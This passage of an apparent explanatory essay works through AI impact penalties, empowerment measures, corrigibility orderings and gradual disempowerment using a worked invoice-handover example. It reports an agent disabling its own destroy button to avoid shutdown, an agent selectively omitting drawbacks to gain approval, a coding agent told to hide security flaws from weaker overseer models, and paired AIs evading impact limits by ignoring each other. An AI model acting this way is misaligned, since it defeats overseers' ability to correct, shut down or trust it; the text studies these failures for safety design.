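Suppose the firm's ten future tasks are ten such options, with α₁ = 1, α₂ = 100 and no discounting. Doing nothing leaves all ten available and earns 100. The handover without practice earns 50 + 80 = 130, and the handover with practice mornings earns 47 + 100 = 147. So the agent arranges the practice, as it did under the measure assumed in the invoice example.

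The result depends on how the designer defines the option. If the option of approving an invoice by hand is defined to require a clerk with access to the payment system, practice no longer keeps it open once the clerks have lost their access. The handover then earns 47 + 80 = 127 with practice and 130 without it, so the agent lets the skill lapse.

It also matters whose prospects the formula includes. Suppose the designer gives each group its own coefficient. Compared with doing nothing, the handover reduces the clerks' expected future reward by 30 if their skill lapses and by 20 if they keep practising. It raises the suppliers' expected future reward by 12, because they are paid sooner, and the customers' by 30, because prices fall. The suppliers and customers each have a coefficient of 1 whenever the designer includes them.

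| Who is included | Skill lapses | Clerks keep practising | Agent refuses the handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | Clerks' coefficient below 0.3 | 0.3 to 2.35 | Above 2.35 |
| Clerks and suppliers | Below 0.3 | 0.3 to 2.95 | Above 2.95 |
| Clerks, suppliers and customers | Below 0.3 | 0.3 to 4.45 | Above 4.45 |

The gains to suppliers and customers do not affect the choice about practice, because they are the same either way. But they make the clerks' loss less likely to prevent the handover. Choosing the clerks' coefficient raises the same difficulties as choosing a penalty weight, and the designer must also decide whom to include in the sum.

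The general formula averages over everyone, which dilutes the clerks' share. If the average covers only the three clerks, practice is worthwhile once α₂ exceeds 0.9, but if it covers 300 people, α₂ has to exceed 90.

Alamdari and colleagues offer two other ways to combine people's prospects. One uses only the worst case, so the clerks' loss would have no effect if the firm also employed a cleaner whose prospects were worse than theirs throughout. The other replaces V(s′) with the smaller of V(s′) and V(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state, so that one person's gain cannot make up for another's loss. This would make the threshold for refusal 2.35 in every row of the table. However, it uses the starting-state baseline, which can cause interference.

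The rules also produced different behaviour in an example where several agents wanted to play with the same doll. Under the average rule, the first agent left the doll near most of the others. Under the worst-case rule, it reduced the distance for whoever was furthest away. Under the rule against negative change, it left the doll where it was, because moving it would have disadvantaged one agent.

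Most of these formulas add other people's prospects only when the agent finishes its task, and a task like handling invoices never finishes. Alamdari and colleagues recognise that an agent may also avoid finishing to escape a penalty for the harm it has done. They prove that it will still finish if there is no discounting, every step has a negative reward and some policy is certain to finish. The version for agents acting at the same time avoids the problem by counting the rewards others receive along the way. But a skill that nobody needs until an emergency may then contribute nothing for years.

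The method also needs realistic value functions, and Alamdari and colleagues leave open how to obtain them. There is no obvious common scale for comparing a clerk's loss with a supplier's gain, either. Tong and colleagues let the agent imagine itself in other people's positions, so it doesn't have to learn separate values for them. Their agent could get trapped in a vat too, so it could judge a trapped person's situation from its own experience.

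The empathy reward worked well for vats, even when the trapped person was away from the shortest route and an agent without the reward rescued nobody. The side-effects penalty was still useful. In a world where nobody was trapped, the agent left 99.2% of the vats intact when it had both, but only 0.7% with the empathy reward alone. But an invoice agent does not lose its skill for lack of practice, so it may learn little about a clerk's loss of skill by putting itself in her position.

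*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tests a more direct penalty on agents built from language models. The agents received requests for favours, some of which could harm an absent team. When the researchers penalized harmful favours, the share of these risky favours that harmed that team fell from 43.9% to 24.1%. The share of favours the agents granted also fell, from 77.5% to 70.5%. An automatic check that reported errors caused by earlier actions could help the agents keep granting favours, but in safer ways. Such a check could protect the clerks only if somebody had written a test for their skill.

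### Measuring people's influence

Other recent work measures how much a person's actions affect what happens. Yang and colleagues use empowerment, which they define as

E = I(A; S_H | S₀)

This is the mutual information between a person's next H actions, A, and the state H steps later, S_H, given the present state S₀. It measures in bits how much one could learn about the later state from the person's actions. Suppose a clerk approves half of the invoices and rejects the rest, and the model cannot predict which. Each decision then gives her one bit of influence over whether the supplier gets paid. After the handover, nothing she does changes the outcome, so the measure falls to zero, even if the agent makes exactly the decisions she would have made.

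By this measure, however, a clerk who approves 99 out of 100 invoices has only about 0.08 bits of influence over each, although the one rejection may be the reason for having a clerk at all. Krakovna and colleagues also note that empowerment can stay the same when one option replaces another. If a clerk moves to a department where she has as much influence as before, the measure may show no loss, even though nobody can approve invoices by hand any more.

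Yang and colleagues used the measure to study an assistant that served one user while a bystander pursued her own goals nearby. They generated 400 small grid worlds, 100 for each of four levels of assistant ability, and trained the assistant separately on two objectives. In 27% to 96% of the worlds, depending on the ability and the objective, the assistant left the bystander with less empowerment than a randomly acting one would have left her.

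Both extremes came from the most capable assistant, which could move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps. It disempowered the bystander in 96% of the worlds when it tried to infer the user's goal and help with it, and in 27% when it maximized the user's empowerment. Clerks whose employer uses an agent are in a similar position to the bystander, except that the employer may have asked for the clerks' loss.

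In a further test on 110 layouts, Yang and colleagues made the assistant maximize the sum of both people's empowerment. The bystander gained empowerment in 52% of the 106 layouts where the assistant had previously disempowered her, and saw no significant change in the rest. But the user earned significantly less reward. The sum weighted both people equally, and Yang and colleagues say there is no established answer to the question of whom an assistant should favour.

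Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, measure instead what people can achieve. Their approach resembles that of *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), which defines power as the ability to attain a wide range of possible goals. For each person h and possible goal g, they calculate a capability C between 0 and 1, the probability that the person attains the goal, discounted for delay. They then combine these into the person's power, and everyone's power into a total:

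I_h = log₂ Σ_g C^ζ

P = −log₂ Σ_h 2^(−ξ · I_h)

The paper recommends setting ζ at 2, which favours goals that people can attain reliably. A higher ξ gives more protection to the people with the least power. With ξ = 2, for example, if four people have one bit of power each and one of them loses hers, no gain to the other three can make up for it. This would stop a designer from offsetting a clerk's loss by adding up small gains to customers, but only if the clerk had very little power to begin with.

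The firm's request also counts. Heitzig and Potham argue that their robot would eventually obey an order, because otherwise the person who gave it could not achieve the goal behind it. A manager's ability to have the clerks replaced is therefore part of his power, and the agent has to weigh it against the clerks' power.

They calculate capability with the agent's help included. Suppose the manager's possible goals are the firm's ten future tasks, and ignore discounting. Before the handover he can attain all ten, which gives him log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits. If the clerks forget the work but the agent can do it for him, he still has 3.32 bits. Without the agent he could attain only eight, which would give him log₂ 8, or 3 bits, but the formula doesn't measure this dependence.

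Heitzig and Potham suggest making the robot assume that it may stop working or become corrupted. If the manager had a 10% chance of losing its help with the two tasks, his capability for each would be 0.9, and his power would be log₂(8 + 2 × 0.9²), or about 3.27 bits, which is 0.06 bits less than if the help were certain. Keeping the clerks in practice would restore those 0.06 bits, so the agent would have a small reason to do it, and a larger one if it assumed it was more likely to fail.

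## Penalties that set a limit or prompt a question

Even when the deviation measure includes the clerks' abilities, the agent goes ahead whenever the job is worth more than the penalty. Designers can prevent this by ranking low impact above the task, or by forbidding losses beyond a fixed limit. They can also let the penalty weight rise until bad outcomes become rare, or have the agent check with its principal when the penalty is high.

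### Ranking impact above the task

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes an agent with five separate goals in strict order. It should defer to people, keep its off-switch working, tell the truth, have little impact and, last of all, do its task. The aim is corrigibility, which means that people can correct the agent or shut it down. The agent maximizes

U = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅

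where U₁ to U₅ score the five goals in that order. The gaps between the weights α₁ to α₅ are meant to stop a gain on a lower goal from making up for a loss on a higher one. The score for impact is

U₄ = −(1/k) · Σᵢ |E_b[uᵢ] − E_b′[uᵢ]|

Here u₁ to uₖ are auxiliary scores between 0 and 1, such as whether the off-switch works. E_b is the expected score given what the agent believes before it acts, and E_b′ is the expected score one step later. This adapts attainable utility preservation to an agent that cannot see the whole state of the world. The task reward lies between −B and B, and the weight on impact has to satisfy

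α₄ > (2B / c) · α₅

where c is the smallest impact above zero that the agent can have.

In the invoice example, let B be 50 and α₅ be 1, and let each of ten scores indicate whether one future task is still possible. The smallest impact is one lost task, or 0.1, so α₄ must exceed 1,000. Losing two tasks then adds more than 200 to the penalty. The firm cannot offset this by valuing the handover more highly, because the task reward is capped at 50. The same is true of any plan with measured impact, if the agent has an alternative with none.

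Nayebi proves this for a single-round game in which the agent can act at once, shut itself down, or propose an action and wait for a person's approval. Under the best policy, the agent always waits, leaves the off-switch alone, tells the truth, and has zero impact, and it pursues the task only within those limits. The impact step of the proof compares an agent that has some impact with one that has none, so it assumes that an option with no impact exists.

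The list of scores determines whether the handover has such an option. The practice mornings keep all ten future tasks possible, so the agent proposes a handover with practice, which is worth 47. It would do the same if practice used up 40 of the 50 points. The ranking therefore protects the clerks' skill more firmly than an ordinary penalty does.

Suppose the designer adds an eleventh score for whether a clerk approves the weekly invoices. Every version of the requested handover lowers that score. In Nayebi's multi-round version, the agent can propose any action from a list. If the list includes doing nothing, the agent can satisfy all four higher goals by asking for permission to do nothing.

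If the handover is the only action the agent can propose, the ranking makes the agent better off when the firm refuses, though the agent still waits for approval. With eleven scores, α₄ has to exceed 1,100, so an approved handover with practice is worth about 47 − 100 = −53, while a refusal is worth 0. Suppose a full account of the plan wins approval nine times out of ten, and a list of its drawbacks four times out of ten. Sending the full account is then worth about −48 and sending the list about −21, so the agent sends the list. The truthfulness rule does not prevent this because, as Nayebi notes, a truthful message can still omit crucial information.

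A further theorem limits the probability of failure for agents that run for many rounds and have learned their goals imperfectly. Failure includes acting without approval, lying and having any impact at all, so completing a task with an unavoidable impact counts as a failure even when the firm has approved it. The theorem also requires very large gaps between the weights. When the smallest impact is 0.1, raising the weights can create those gaps only if the agent values each month at less than about a twentieth of the month before. Otherwise, designers have to clip the rewards as well.

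U₄ also measures effects only one step ahead, so like a stepwise baseline without rollouts, it can miss the delayed loss of skill. The designer would need scores that measure later effects, such as the chance that a clerk could still approve invoices in a year.

Nayebi also proves that people benefit on balance if the overseer stops the agent whenever acting would be worse than not acting. Benefit here means task reward, which covers the clerks' loss only if the designer included it.

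### A floor under human power

A designer can set a minimum for some total instead of ruling out every impact. Such a limit is related to a penalty because, as Lindner and colleagues point out, a penalty weight can be read as how strongly an implied limit discourages deviation. Stating the limit directly lets that weight rise as high as necessary.

Heitzig and Potham suggest such a limit for their measure of human power, which reflects how many possible goals people can attain. The limit applies to a long-term version:

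L(sₜ) = −log₂ E[(Σᵤ γ^(u−t) · 2^(−η·P(sᵤ)))^ρ]

P(sᵤ) is everyone's combined power at time u, γ is the discount factor, and the sum starts at the present time t. A higher η favours power that stays even over time, and a higher ρ favours futures that are less uncertain.

Their main proposal is for the agent to increase this total rather than keep it above a floor. They tested an earlier version in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, using a small grid world in which a locked door blocked a person's way. The agent did not know where the person wanted to go. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

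An alternative mentioned in the 2026 paper is for an agent to pursue some other objective on condition that L never falls below L(s₀), its value at the start. This uses the starting-state baseline as a constraint, so any fall below it is forbidden, whatever the task reward.

We can apply this to the handover, counting only present power and setting ξ, Heitzig and Potham's parameter for protecting the least powerful, to 1. Each person with I bits of power then adds 2^(−I) to a sum, and a larger sum means less combined power. Suppose three clerks and six customers can each attain eight goals, which gives them 3 bits each and a sum of 9/8. The handover halves the number of goals each clerk can attain, so the clerks have 2 bits each and the sum rises to 12/8. Combined power has fallen below its starting value, so the agent may not proceed even if the firm values the handover at 5,000 points.

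The agent could still make the handover permissible in two ways. It could find the clerks new posts in which they can again attain eight goals, since the measure does not depend on which goals they are. Or it could lower prices enough that each of the six customers can attain sixteen goals instead of eight, which returns the sum to 9/8. So task reward cannot make up for the clerks' loss, but gains in other people's power can. Neither change would preserve anyone's ability to approve invoices by hand.

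The floor may also be too low from the start, because L averages over the futures that the agent's model predicts. If the model already predicts that the firm will replace the clerks, L(s₀) includes part of their loss.

Heitzig and Potham warn that a floor may leave the agent with no permissible action. This could happen in Case B, where the firm moves the clerks before it switches the agent on. If the clerks lose power as a result and the agent cannot make up for it, every option breaks the rule, including doing nothing. The designer then needs another rule for choosing among forbidden actions.

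If the agent can restore the clerks' power, the floor requires it to do so. This is interference again, but without the limit that a penalty sets. An agent penalized 20 points a month because the clerks are out of practice will accept the penalty if avoiding it would use up 30. Under a floor, it has to restore the clerks' power however much task reward it gives up.

The agent may also resist changes that people have chosen. Heitzig and Potham's agent tries to learn only what each person could attain, not their actual goals. Suppose a clerk is glad to give up handling invoices for a quieter job with fewer options. The measured loss is the same as if the firm had forced her to move, so the agent has to prevent the move or make up for the loss elsewhere.

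The firm could meet similar resistance if it tried to remove the agent. Heitzig and Potham analyse an agent that is built to increase human power and can disable its own pause and destroy buttons. It usually leaves the pause button working but disables the destroy button, because people would permanently lose its help if it were destroyed. In one simulation, a person had 100 bits of power with the agent's help and 90 without it. The agent kept the pause button working as long as the chance of being paused at each step was below about 1 in 11. A floor could also lead the agent to resist removal after the handover. Once the clerks have forgotten the work, the firm depends on the agent to pay its suppliers, and removing it could push people's power below the starting value.

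Heitzig and Potham also describe a limit based on present power. An agent serving its current principal may take an action only if

E[2^(−L(s′))] ≤ 2^(−η·P(s)) / (1 − γ)

where s is the present state and s′ the next one. The right-hand side describes a future in which people's power stays at its present level. This limit would forbid a handover that is expected to reduce power in the long run, but it does not require the agent to undo old losses. In Case B, suppose that the clerks' skill is part of their power and nothing makes up for its loss. For the first four months, present power still includes the skill, so the agent has no permissible action unless it can arrange practice. From month 5 the skill has gone from the standard too, and the agent may carry on without it.

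### A weight that adjusts itself

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* keeps the trade-off between reward and penalty, but adjusts the weight according to how things turn out. Before each action, a group of overseers, which can be weaker AI models, score the agent's options. The penalty is the total difference between their scores for an option and their scores for a cautious baseline action. After each action, the weight λ changes as follows:

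λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + g · (ℓₜ − α)

The loss ℓₜ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how bad the outcome was, α is the average loss the designer will tolerate, and g is the step size. The weight rises after a bad outcome and falls slightly after a harmless one.

After t + 1 actions, the average loss is guaranteed to be at most

α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/g + 1) / (t + 1)

where λ₀ is the initial weight and λ̄ is a weight high enough to make the agent always choose the baseline action. The second term shrinks towards zero as the agent acts more often. The guarantee holds for any sequence of situations, even one that an adversary has chosen. It assumes that the baseline action never causes a loss and that the overseers' scores distinguish every other action from it.

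In the main experiment, a coding agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three solutions to each of 300 real software issues. For about half the issues, the researchers secretly told it to hide a security flaw in the most thorough solution. Ten overseers based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, each reviewed the solutions alongside four random files from the project.

| Rule for choosing a solution | Flawed solutions chosen | Issues solved |
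|---|---|---|
| Always the most cautious | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method also adapted when conditions changed. In a test with a target of 5%, the researchers raised the chance of sabotage from 20% to 80% partway through. While the chance was 80%, the agent chose flawed solutions 6.1% of the time, compared with 18.2% for a system in which the overseers voted and the threshold adjusted itself. In a text adventure game, setting a target of 15% reduced ethical violations from 21.5% to 12.7% without lowering the agent's reward.

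How this would affect the clerks depends on what the designer counts as a loss. Suppose that only wrong payments count, that α is 0.05 and that g is 100. The weight falls by 5 after each decision without a wrong payment and rises by 95 after a serious wrong payment. At an initial weight of 260, the agent refuses a handover with a deviation of 0.2. After three decisions without a wrong payment, the weight is 245 and the agent accepts. After another 48 such decisions, the weight is 5, and an agent carrying out a similar handover elsewhere in the firm would throw the manual away. The weight falls because the payments are correct, regardless of how the handovers affect the clerks.

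The designer could also count the clerks' lapsed skill as a loss, but the penalty's weight would rise only after the skill had gone. *Calibrating Conservatism* extends the guarantee to delayed feedback but states that the method is less suitable for extremely rare catastrophes because it controls a long-run rate. A firm hands over its invoices only once, so raising the weight afterwards would not help those clerks.

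The loss used in the adventure game comes close to separating entailed from separable harm:

ℓ(s, a) = max(0, v(s, a) − minₐ′ v(s, a′))

Here v(s, a) is the number of ethical violations that action a involves in state s, and the minimum is over all available actions. Only avoidable violations count. If every option on the invoice agent's list carries out the handover, the end of the clerks' role cancels out, but discarding the manual still counts. If the list also includes declining the job, the end of the role counts too. The weight therefore depends on the judgement of whoever defines the loss and draws up the options. A firm that asked for the handover is unlikely to record it as a bad outcome.

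### Asking the principal

Lindner and colleagues suggest that a high penalty could serve as a signal for the designer to give feedback, instead of directly reducing the agent's reward. They think this could help most when the task reward conflicts with the penalty, as it does in the handover.

Suppose the invoice agent plans for task reward alone, but must ask the manager before carrying out any plan with a penalty of 15 or more. Its best plan is to hold no practice mornings and discard the manual, which loses three future tasks. At a weight of 100 the penalty is 30, so the agent asks whether to proceed. The manager wants the clerks replaced and says yes.

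The agent then does what it would have done without a penalty. An ordinary penalty would have made it keep the manual and, if the handover were treated as a single event, also arrange the practice. A bare yes therefore preserves less for the firm than an ordinary penalty would have.

Heitzig and Potham expect their agent to ask for confirmation too, mainly because the order might be a mistake. In their example, a person gives the wrong answer 10% of the time and slightly prefers quick results. Asking for one confirmation raises her chance of getting what she wants, discounted for delay, from 0.89 to 0.96. A second confirmation would lower it slightly, because it takes longer and gives her another chance to answer wrongly. Asking for confirmation protects a manager who chose the wrong option by accident, but a manager who meant the order will confirm it.

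The agent's question is more useful if it sets out the alternatives:

| Way of carrying out the handover | Task reward | Future tasks lost |
|---|---|---|
| No practice, discard the manual | 50 | 3 |
| No practice, keep the manual | 49 | 2 |
| Practice, discard the manual | 47 | 1 |
| Practice, keep the manual | 46 | 0 |

The clerks lose their role in every row, so the manager's confirmation that he wants them replaced does not settle which row he wants. He can now see that giving up 4 points of task reward would keep all ten future tasks possible. He may still choose the first row, but he would do so knowing about the losses, which his original instruction did not mention.

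The agent also needs a sensible rule for when to ask. Nayebi's agent waits for approval before every action, which could take up much of the time the firm hoped to save. An agent that asks only when the total penalty exceeds a threshold will ask fewer questions, but not always the right ones. At a threshold of 15, an agent that holds the practice mornings can discard the manual without asking, because losing one future task adds only 10 to the penalty. If the designer also includes the clerks' role in the measure, the agent may keep asking about the one loss the manager requested.

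A designer could instead have the agent ask whenever its preferred plan causes more deviation than some other plan that would still fulfil the request. Both plans share the loss that the request entails, so that loss cancels out, and the agent asks about the manual and the practice mornings but not about the role. This works only if the penalty counts those losses. In Case B, the inaction baseline already includes the clerks' loss of skill, so the agent would not ask about practice. The agent also directs its question to the manager, although the clerks may know better than he does which invoices still need someone who can work from the paper files.

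## Many requested delegations at once

In Case A, where the agent itself takes the clerks off the queue, the inaction baseline records their lost skill only because they would still be approving invoices if the agent had never acted. But a firm that wants to automate the work may have another way to do it. The loss may also depend on what other firms do with their own agents.

### The rival system

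Suppose that if the agent did nothing in month 1, the firm would buy a rival system that month, and the rival would take over the queue. The clerks' skill then lapses in month 5 in the baseline as well as in reality, so the deviation is zero. The rival's designers could make the same calculation with the two products swapped. Whichever system the firm buys displaces the clerks without a penalty, because the other would have displaced them anyway.

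If the firm needed until month 3 to install the rival, the skill would lapse in month 7 in the baseline. The agent would incur the penalty of 20 only in months 5 and 6, a total of 40, compared with 160 over the first year if there were no rival. It would have a reason to keep the clerks in practice only through month 6.

Usually nobody knows whether the firm would buy a rival system. Let q be the chance that it would, and treat the handover as a single event again. The expected penalty for letting the skill lapse is 20 × (1 − q), so practice mornings that use up 3 points are worthwhile only while q is below 0.85. As more companies sell such systems, q rises and the penalty protects the clerks less.

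Making an AI ignore later attempts to switch it on, an idea from Armstrong and Levinstein, would not remove a competitor's product from the baseline. A designer could instead assume that the firm would have kept its clerks. The penalty would then include the loss of their jobs, but the baseline would no longer describe what would have happened.

### The training college

Suppose 100 firms take trainees from a college that teaches people to approve invoices. The college closes if fewer than 20 firms take trainees, and a firm stops taking them when an agent takes over its invoices. As before, each firm has ten future tasks, eight of which do not depend on its present clerks. One of those eight is opening a branch, which requires newly trained clerks. If the college closes, every firm loses that task. The loss is a deviation of 0.1 for each firm. At a weight of 100, this adds a penalty of 10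 to the penalty of 20 for its own clerks' lost skill.

If all 100 firms hand over their invoices in the same month, the college closes. Each agent compares this with a world in which it did nothing and the other 99 agents went ahead. Only one firm still takes trainees in that world, so the college closes there too. Every agent therefore records zero impact for the closure, although 100 firms have each lost a task.

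Now suppose one firm hands over each month, and each agent's penalty covers only what its own handover changes, with the other firms staying as they are. The first 80 handovers leave at least 20 firms taking trainees. The 81st leaves 19, so the 81st agent records the closure. It still goes ahead, because 50 − 20 − 10 = 20. The last 19 agents record nothing, since the college has already closed.

| Comparison | Deviation from the closure | Sum over 100 firms |
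|---|---|---|
| All hand over at once, each agent against its own inaction | 0 for every agent | 0 |
| Firms hand over in turn, each agent against its own inaction | 0.1 for the 81st agent, 0 for the others | 0.1 |
| All 100 handovers against a world with no agents | 0.1 for every firm | 10 |

Even the 81st agent may avoid most of its penalty if its rollout includes the 82nd firm's plans, because holding back would then keep the college open for only one more month. The deviation falls from 0.1 to 0.001 with the weighted average that Krakovna and colleagues use and a discount factor of 0.99.

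An inaction baseline that runs from the start gives a stranger result. Just after the 81st handover, any one of the 81 firms could have kept the college open by not handing over, so all 81 agents record the closure that month, for a combined penalty of 810. A month later the 82nd firm hands over. No single firm could then have kept the college open, so the combined penalty drops to zero even though the college is still closed.

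The last row of the table uses a joint baseline, in which nobody has deployed any of the agents, so it counts the whole loss of 1,000 points. A vendor that supplied all 100 agents could use this baseline to plan. Each handover is worth 50 − 20 = 30 points before counting the college, so 100 handovers come to 3,000 − 1,000 = 2,000, while 80 come to 2,400. The vendor would do better to stop at 80. It would do better still if all 100 firms handed over their invoices but 20 of them each kept a trainee place, with trainees practising on old invoices. If each place reduced the task reward by 4 points, the total would be 3,000 − 80 = 2,920.

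No single agent can make this trade. If a designer adds the joint comparison to one agent's reward and the other 99 firms hand over regardless, the agent loses 10 points unless it gets at least 19 of those firms to take trainees again. This gives it a reason to interfere with their handovers.

Uncertainty about the other firms can partly restore the penalty. Suppose an agent's measure covers all 100 firms, so the closure counts for 1,000 points, and the agent considers any number of other firms taking trainees, from 0 to 99, equally likely. Its own place matters only if exactly 19 others take trainees, which has a 1 in 100 chance. The expected penalty for dropping the place is therefore 10 points, and the agent keeps the place because that loses it only 4. Once it is more than 99.6% sure that the number is not 19, it drops the place, so a better forecast can make it less protective of the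 college.

### What people together do

Philosophers call a harm overdetermined when so many people act to cause it that none of them could have prevented it alone. In Parfit's example, two men shoot a third at the same moment and either shot would have killed him, so neither shooter makes the victim worse off than he would otherwise have been. Parfit (1984), in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, held that an act can still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. A joint baseline applies the same idea to agents.

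Parfit later withdrew the argument. In a 1988 draft, *What We Together Do*, he says that we never need to appeal to the effects of what people together do. What others do is part of the circumstances when one person decides how to act, but members' acts are not part of the circumstances when their group asks what it should do. Each member can therefore have done the best he could while the group did worse than it could have. The inaction baseline treats what the other 99 firms do as part of the circumstances, and the joint baseline does not.

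Parfit pictures the people in such a case standing in a flat valley, where higher ground means a better outcome. They can climb only by moving together. If trying alone does no harm, anyone who sees any chance that enough others will join in should try. This changes if trying alone makes things slightly worse, as it does with the trainee places, since each reduces the task reward by 4 points.

He also considers gunmen who agree beforehand that both will shoot. Each does wrong by agreeing, because his agreement makes the other's shot more likely. If 100 firms agreed through a trade association to switch on their agents together, each firm's agreement would likewise make the others more likely to switch theirs on. An agent's penalty would not include this effect, because the firms would have agreed before the agent acted.

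*Over-Determined Harms and Harmless Pluralities* (Petersson, 2018) raises a different objection to the appeal to groups. Parfit originally proposed that the group that harms someone is the smallest one such that he would have been better off if none of its members had acted, and Neil Feit has since defended this view. Petersson imagines a journal that rejects a paper if either of two reviewers advises rejection, and both do. If they had not both advised rejection, one of them still would have, and the journal would still have rejected the paper. So the pair makes no more difference than each reviewer does.

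Similarly, the closest alternative to all 100 firms handing over is a world in which 99 did, and the college would close there too. The comparison with a world without any agents is the designer's choice. There is also no unique "smallest group" here, because any 20 firms could have saved the college by holding back. Petersson accepts that the comparison with nobody acting is often reasonable when the acts depend on each other, as with two accomplices. If all the firms use one vendor's agent and would have kept their clerks without it, the joint baseline describes something that could well have happened.

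Barry and Øverland, in *Individual responsibility for carbon emissions*, describe a case similar to the college. Tom and 50 other people shovel garden waste into a lake, and the rising water drowns Robinson on his island. In one version, Robinson would have lived if Tom had held back, so Tom is in the position of the 81st firm. In another, Robinson would have drowned anyway, just as the college would have closed even if one firm had held back when all the firms hand over at once. In a third, Tom is like the last 19 firms because he adds his waste after Robinson has drowned.

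A sceptic about overdetermined harm says that Tom does nothing wrong in the second version, because he makes no difference to Robinson. An inaction baseline gives the same answer for each agent. Barry and Øverland do not claim to refute the sceptic, but they point out that if someone could save Robinson by placing a burden on the people shovelling waste, it seems fair to ask more of them than of a bystander. A levy to keep the college open would similarly seem fairer on the firms that stopped taking trainees than on a nearby bakery, even though no single firm made the difference.

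A designer could instead penalize each agent 10 points, an equal share of the loss (1,000 / 100), for dropping its trainee place. Parfit rejects such shares as a measure of what a person's act does, and the share would not indicate whether one more place could save the college. The penalty would work as an incentive, because every agent would keep its place to avoid losing 10 points, but it would be wasteful, since 100 firms would keep places when 20 would be enough.

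The philosophical dispute has continued. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004) reports Frank Jackson's reply that consequentialists make no mistake when they consider only the effects of single acts. Nefsky's *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance* (2023) argues that a solution must start with how an act can help change the outcome, and that the moral importance of taking part can only build on that.

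*When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) offers designers a useful test. If everyone else is certain to cause a harm whatever one person does, that person has no reason to make a futile gesture, and the others are at fault. A moral theory is at fault only if the people who together cause the harm have all followed it successfully. By this test, an agent is not badly designed if it records zero because 99 other firms use systems with no penalty. But if all 100 agents have the same penalty, each maximizes its reward correctly, and the college still closes, the penalty is at fault.

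### Agents that ignore one another

Armstrong and Levinstein recognise that a series of low-impact AIs might together have a large impact through their separate decisions, even if none would alone. They suggest making the AIs indifferent to one another's existence and outputs, but say that this fixes one problem without proving that no others remain.

Patching the baseline so that each agent calculates its impact as though the other agents were switched off would not save the college. Each agent would assume that the 99 other firms still take trainees, which keeps the college open whatever the agent does, so it would record zero impact. The ordinary inaction baseline also gives zero, but there the reason is that the other firms have already done enough to close the college.

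The same paper uses this gap on purpose. In its example, people want to use a laser to deflect an asteroid heading for Earth. A single low-impact AI would refuse to help, because saving the Earth is a large impact. The designers therefore build two AIs, Alice and Bob. Alice wants to give the correct x-coordinate for the laser, but cares only about worlds in which Bob is off. In those worlds the laser would miss without a y-coordinate, so her answer has little impact. Bob reasons in the same way about the y-coordinate. When both are on, the laser has both coordinates and hits the asteroid, even though each AI expected to have little impact.

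The method is meant to allow only the impact the designers want, since each AI still avoids any other large effect in the worlds it cares about. It fails if the AIs can observe each other. A robot that watches its partner work but has to act as if the partner is off may invent complicated explanations and behave unpredictably. An invoice agent could face the same problem if it read in the firm's email that the college was closing.

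A firm could use the gap without meaning to. If it gave each clerk's work to a separate agent, and each agent assumed the other two agents were off, each would expect two practised clerks to remain, so none would record the loss of the two future tasks.

### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that humanity as a whole could lose its influence by replacing people with AI in steps that each make sense locally. They think economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well now partly because people steer them deliberately by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, but more because these systems cannot run without people. Workers receive about 60% of US national income and spend much of it on what they want. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate.

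If AI does this work more cheaply, institutions have less need to keep people content. This can happen even if no AI seeks power and each does just what its principal asked.

Competition makes it hard for firms to stop delegating. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on close human oversight to fall behind those that give it up. This affects an impact penalty in the same way as the rival system does. If a firm that kept its clerks would soon lose its customers, the clerks lose their posts in the inaction baseline too. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* adds that the first firms and politicians to adopt AI would experience success, not disempowerment, which would encourage others to follow. Likewise, the first 80 firms in the college example would have no reason to regret delegating until the 81st did the same.

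People may also stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace, which makes the replacement more necessary when it comes. Firms might stop taking trainees before they have an agent. Even a joint baseline would then miss the closure if it branched off after the firms changed their plans.

*The Capability Transfer* (2026) also points out that software built from expert skill needs practising experts to keep it up to date as the work changes, whereas a lathe still works when nobody practises the trade it replaced. In earlier cases such experts remained. For example, engineers who still drew by hand wrote the first computer-aided design programs. But an invoice agent might get worse at spotting new kinds of fraud once there were no clerks left to learn from.

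Kulveit and colleagues argue that losses in one system spread to others. A state might tax AI profits and support people who have lost their wages, but they would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments have less reason to answer to their citizens. Companies could also use their profits to lobby against limits on automation. These comparisons make the mechanism plausible but do not show how strong it would be, and no country has yet run without human labour.

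### Objections and replies

*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of critical notes, accepts that most people could lose power this way but doubts that everyone would. People would still own the capital after their labour became worthless, so they would receive the income from AI, and AI advisers could invest it well. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would see the danger and could coordinate to avoid it. The most convincing versions of the argument therefore end with a few people holding power, or require AI systems that do not pursue what people want. The notes estimate that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either alternative.

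Defenders reply that people can own something without controlling it. Britain's tax authority collects revenue in the king's name, but he does not decide how to spend it. Property also depends on a state that enforces it, and somebody who loses her savings cannot fall back on wages if nobody needs her work. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landowners who lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite their wealth. These replies weaken the claim that capital would protect its owners, but they do not show that every owner would lose control. The dispute makes little difference to the clerks, since few of them own much capital.

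The same notes question whether handing decisions to AI is bad at all. Well-aligned systems might decide more competently and less selfishly than people do, and refusing to let them could be a serious mistake. This challenges the value placed on human influence, but not the argument's account of how people would lose it.

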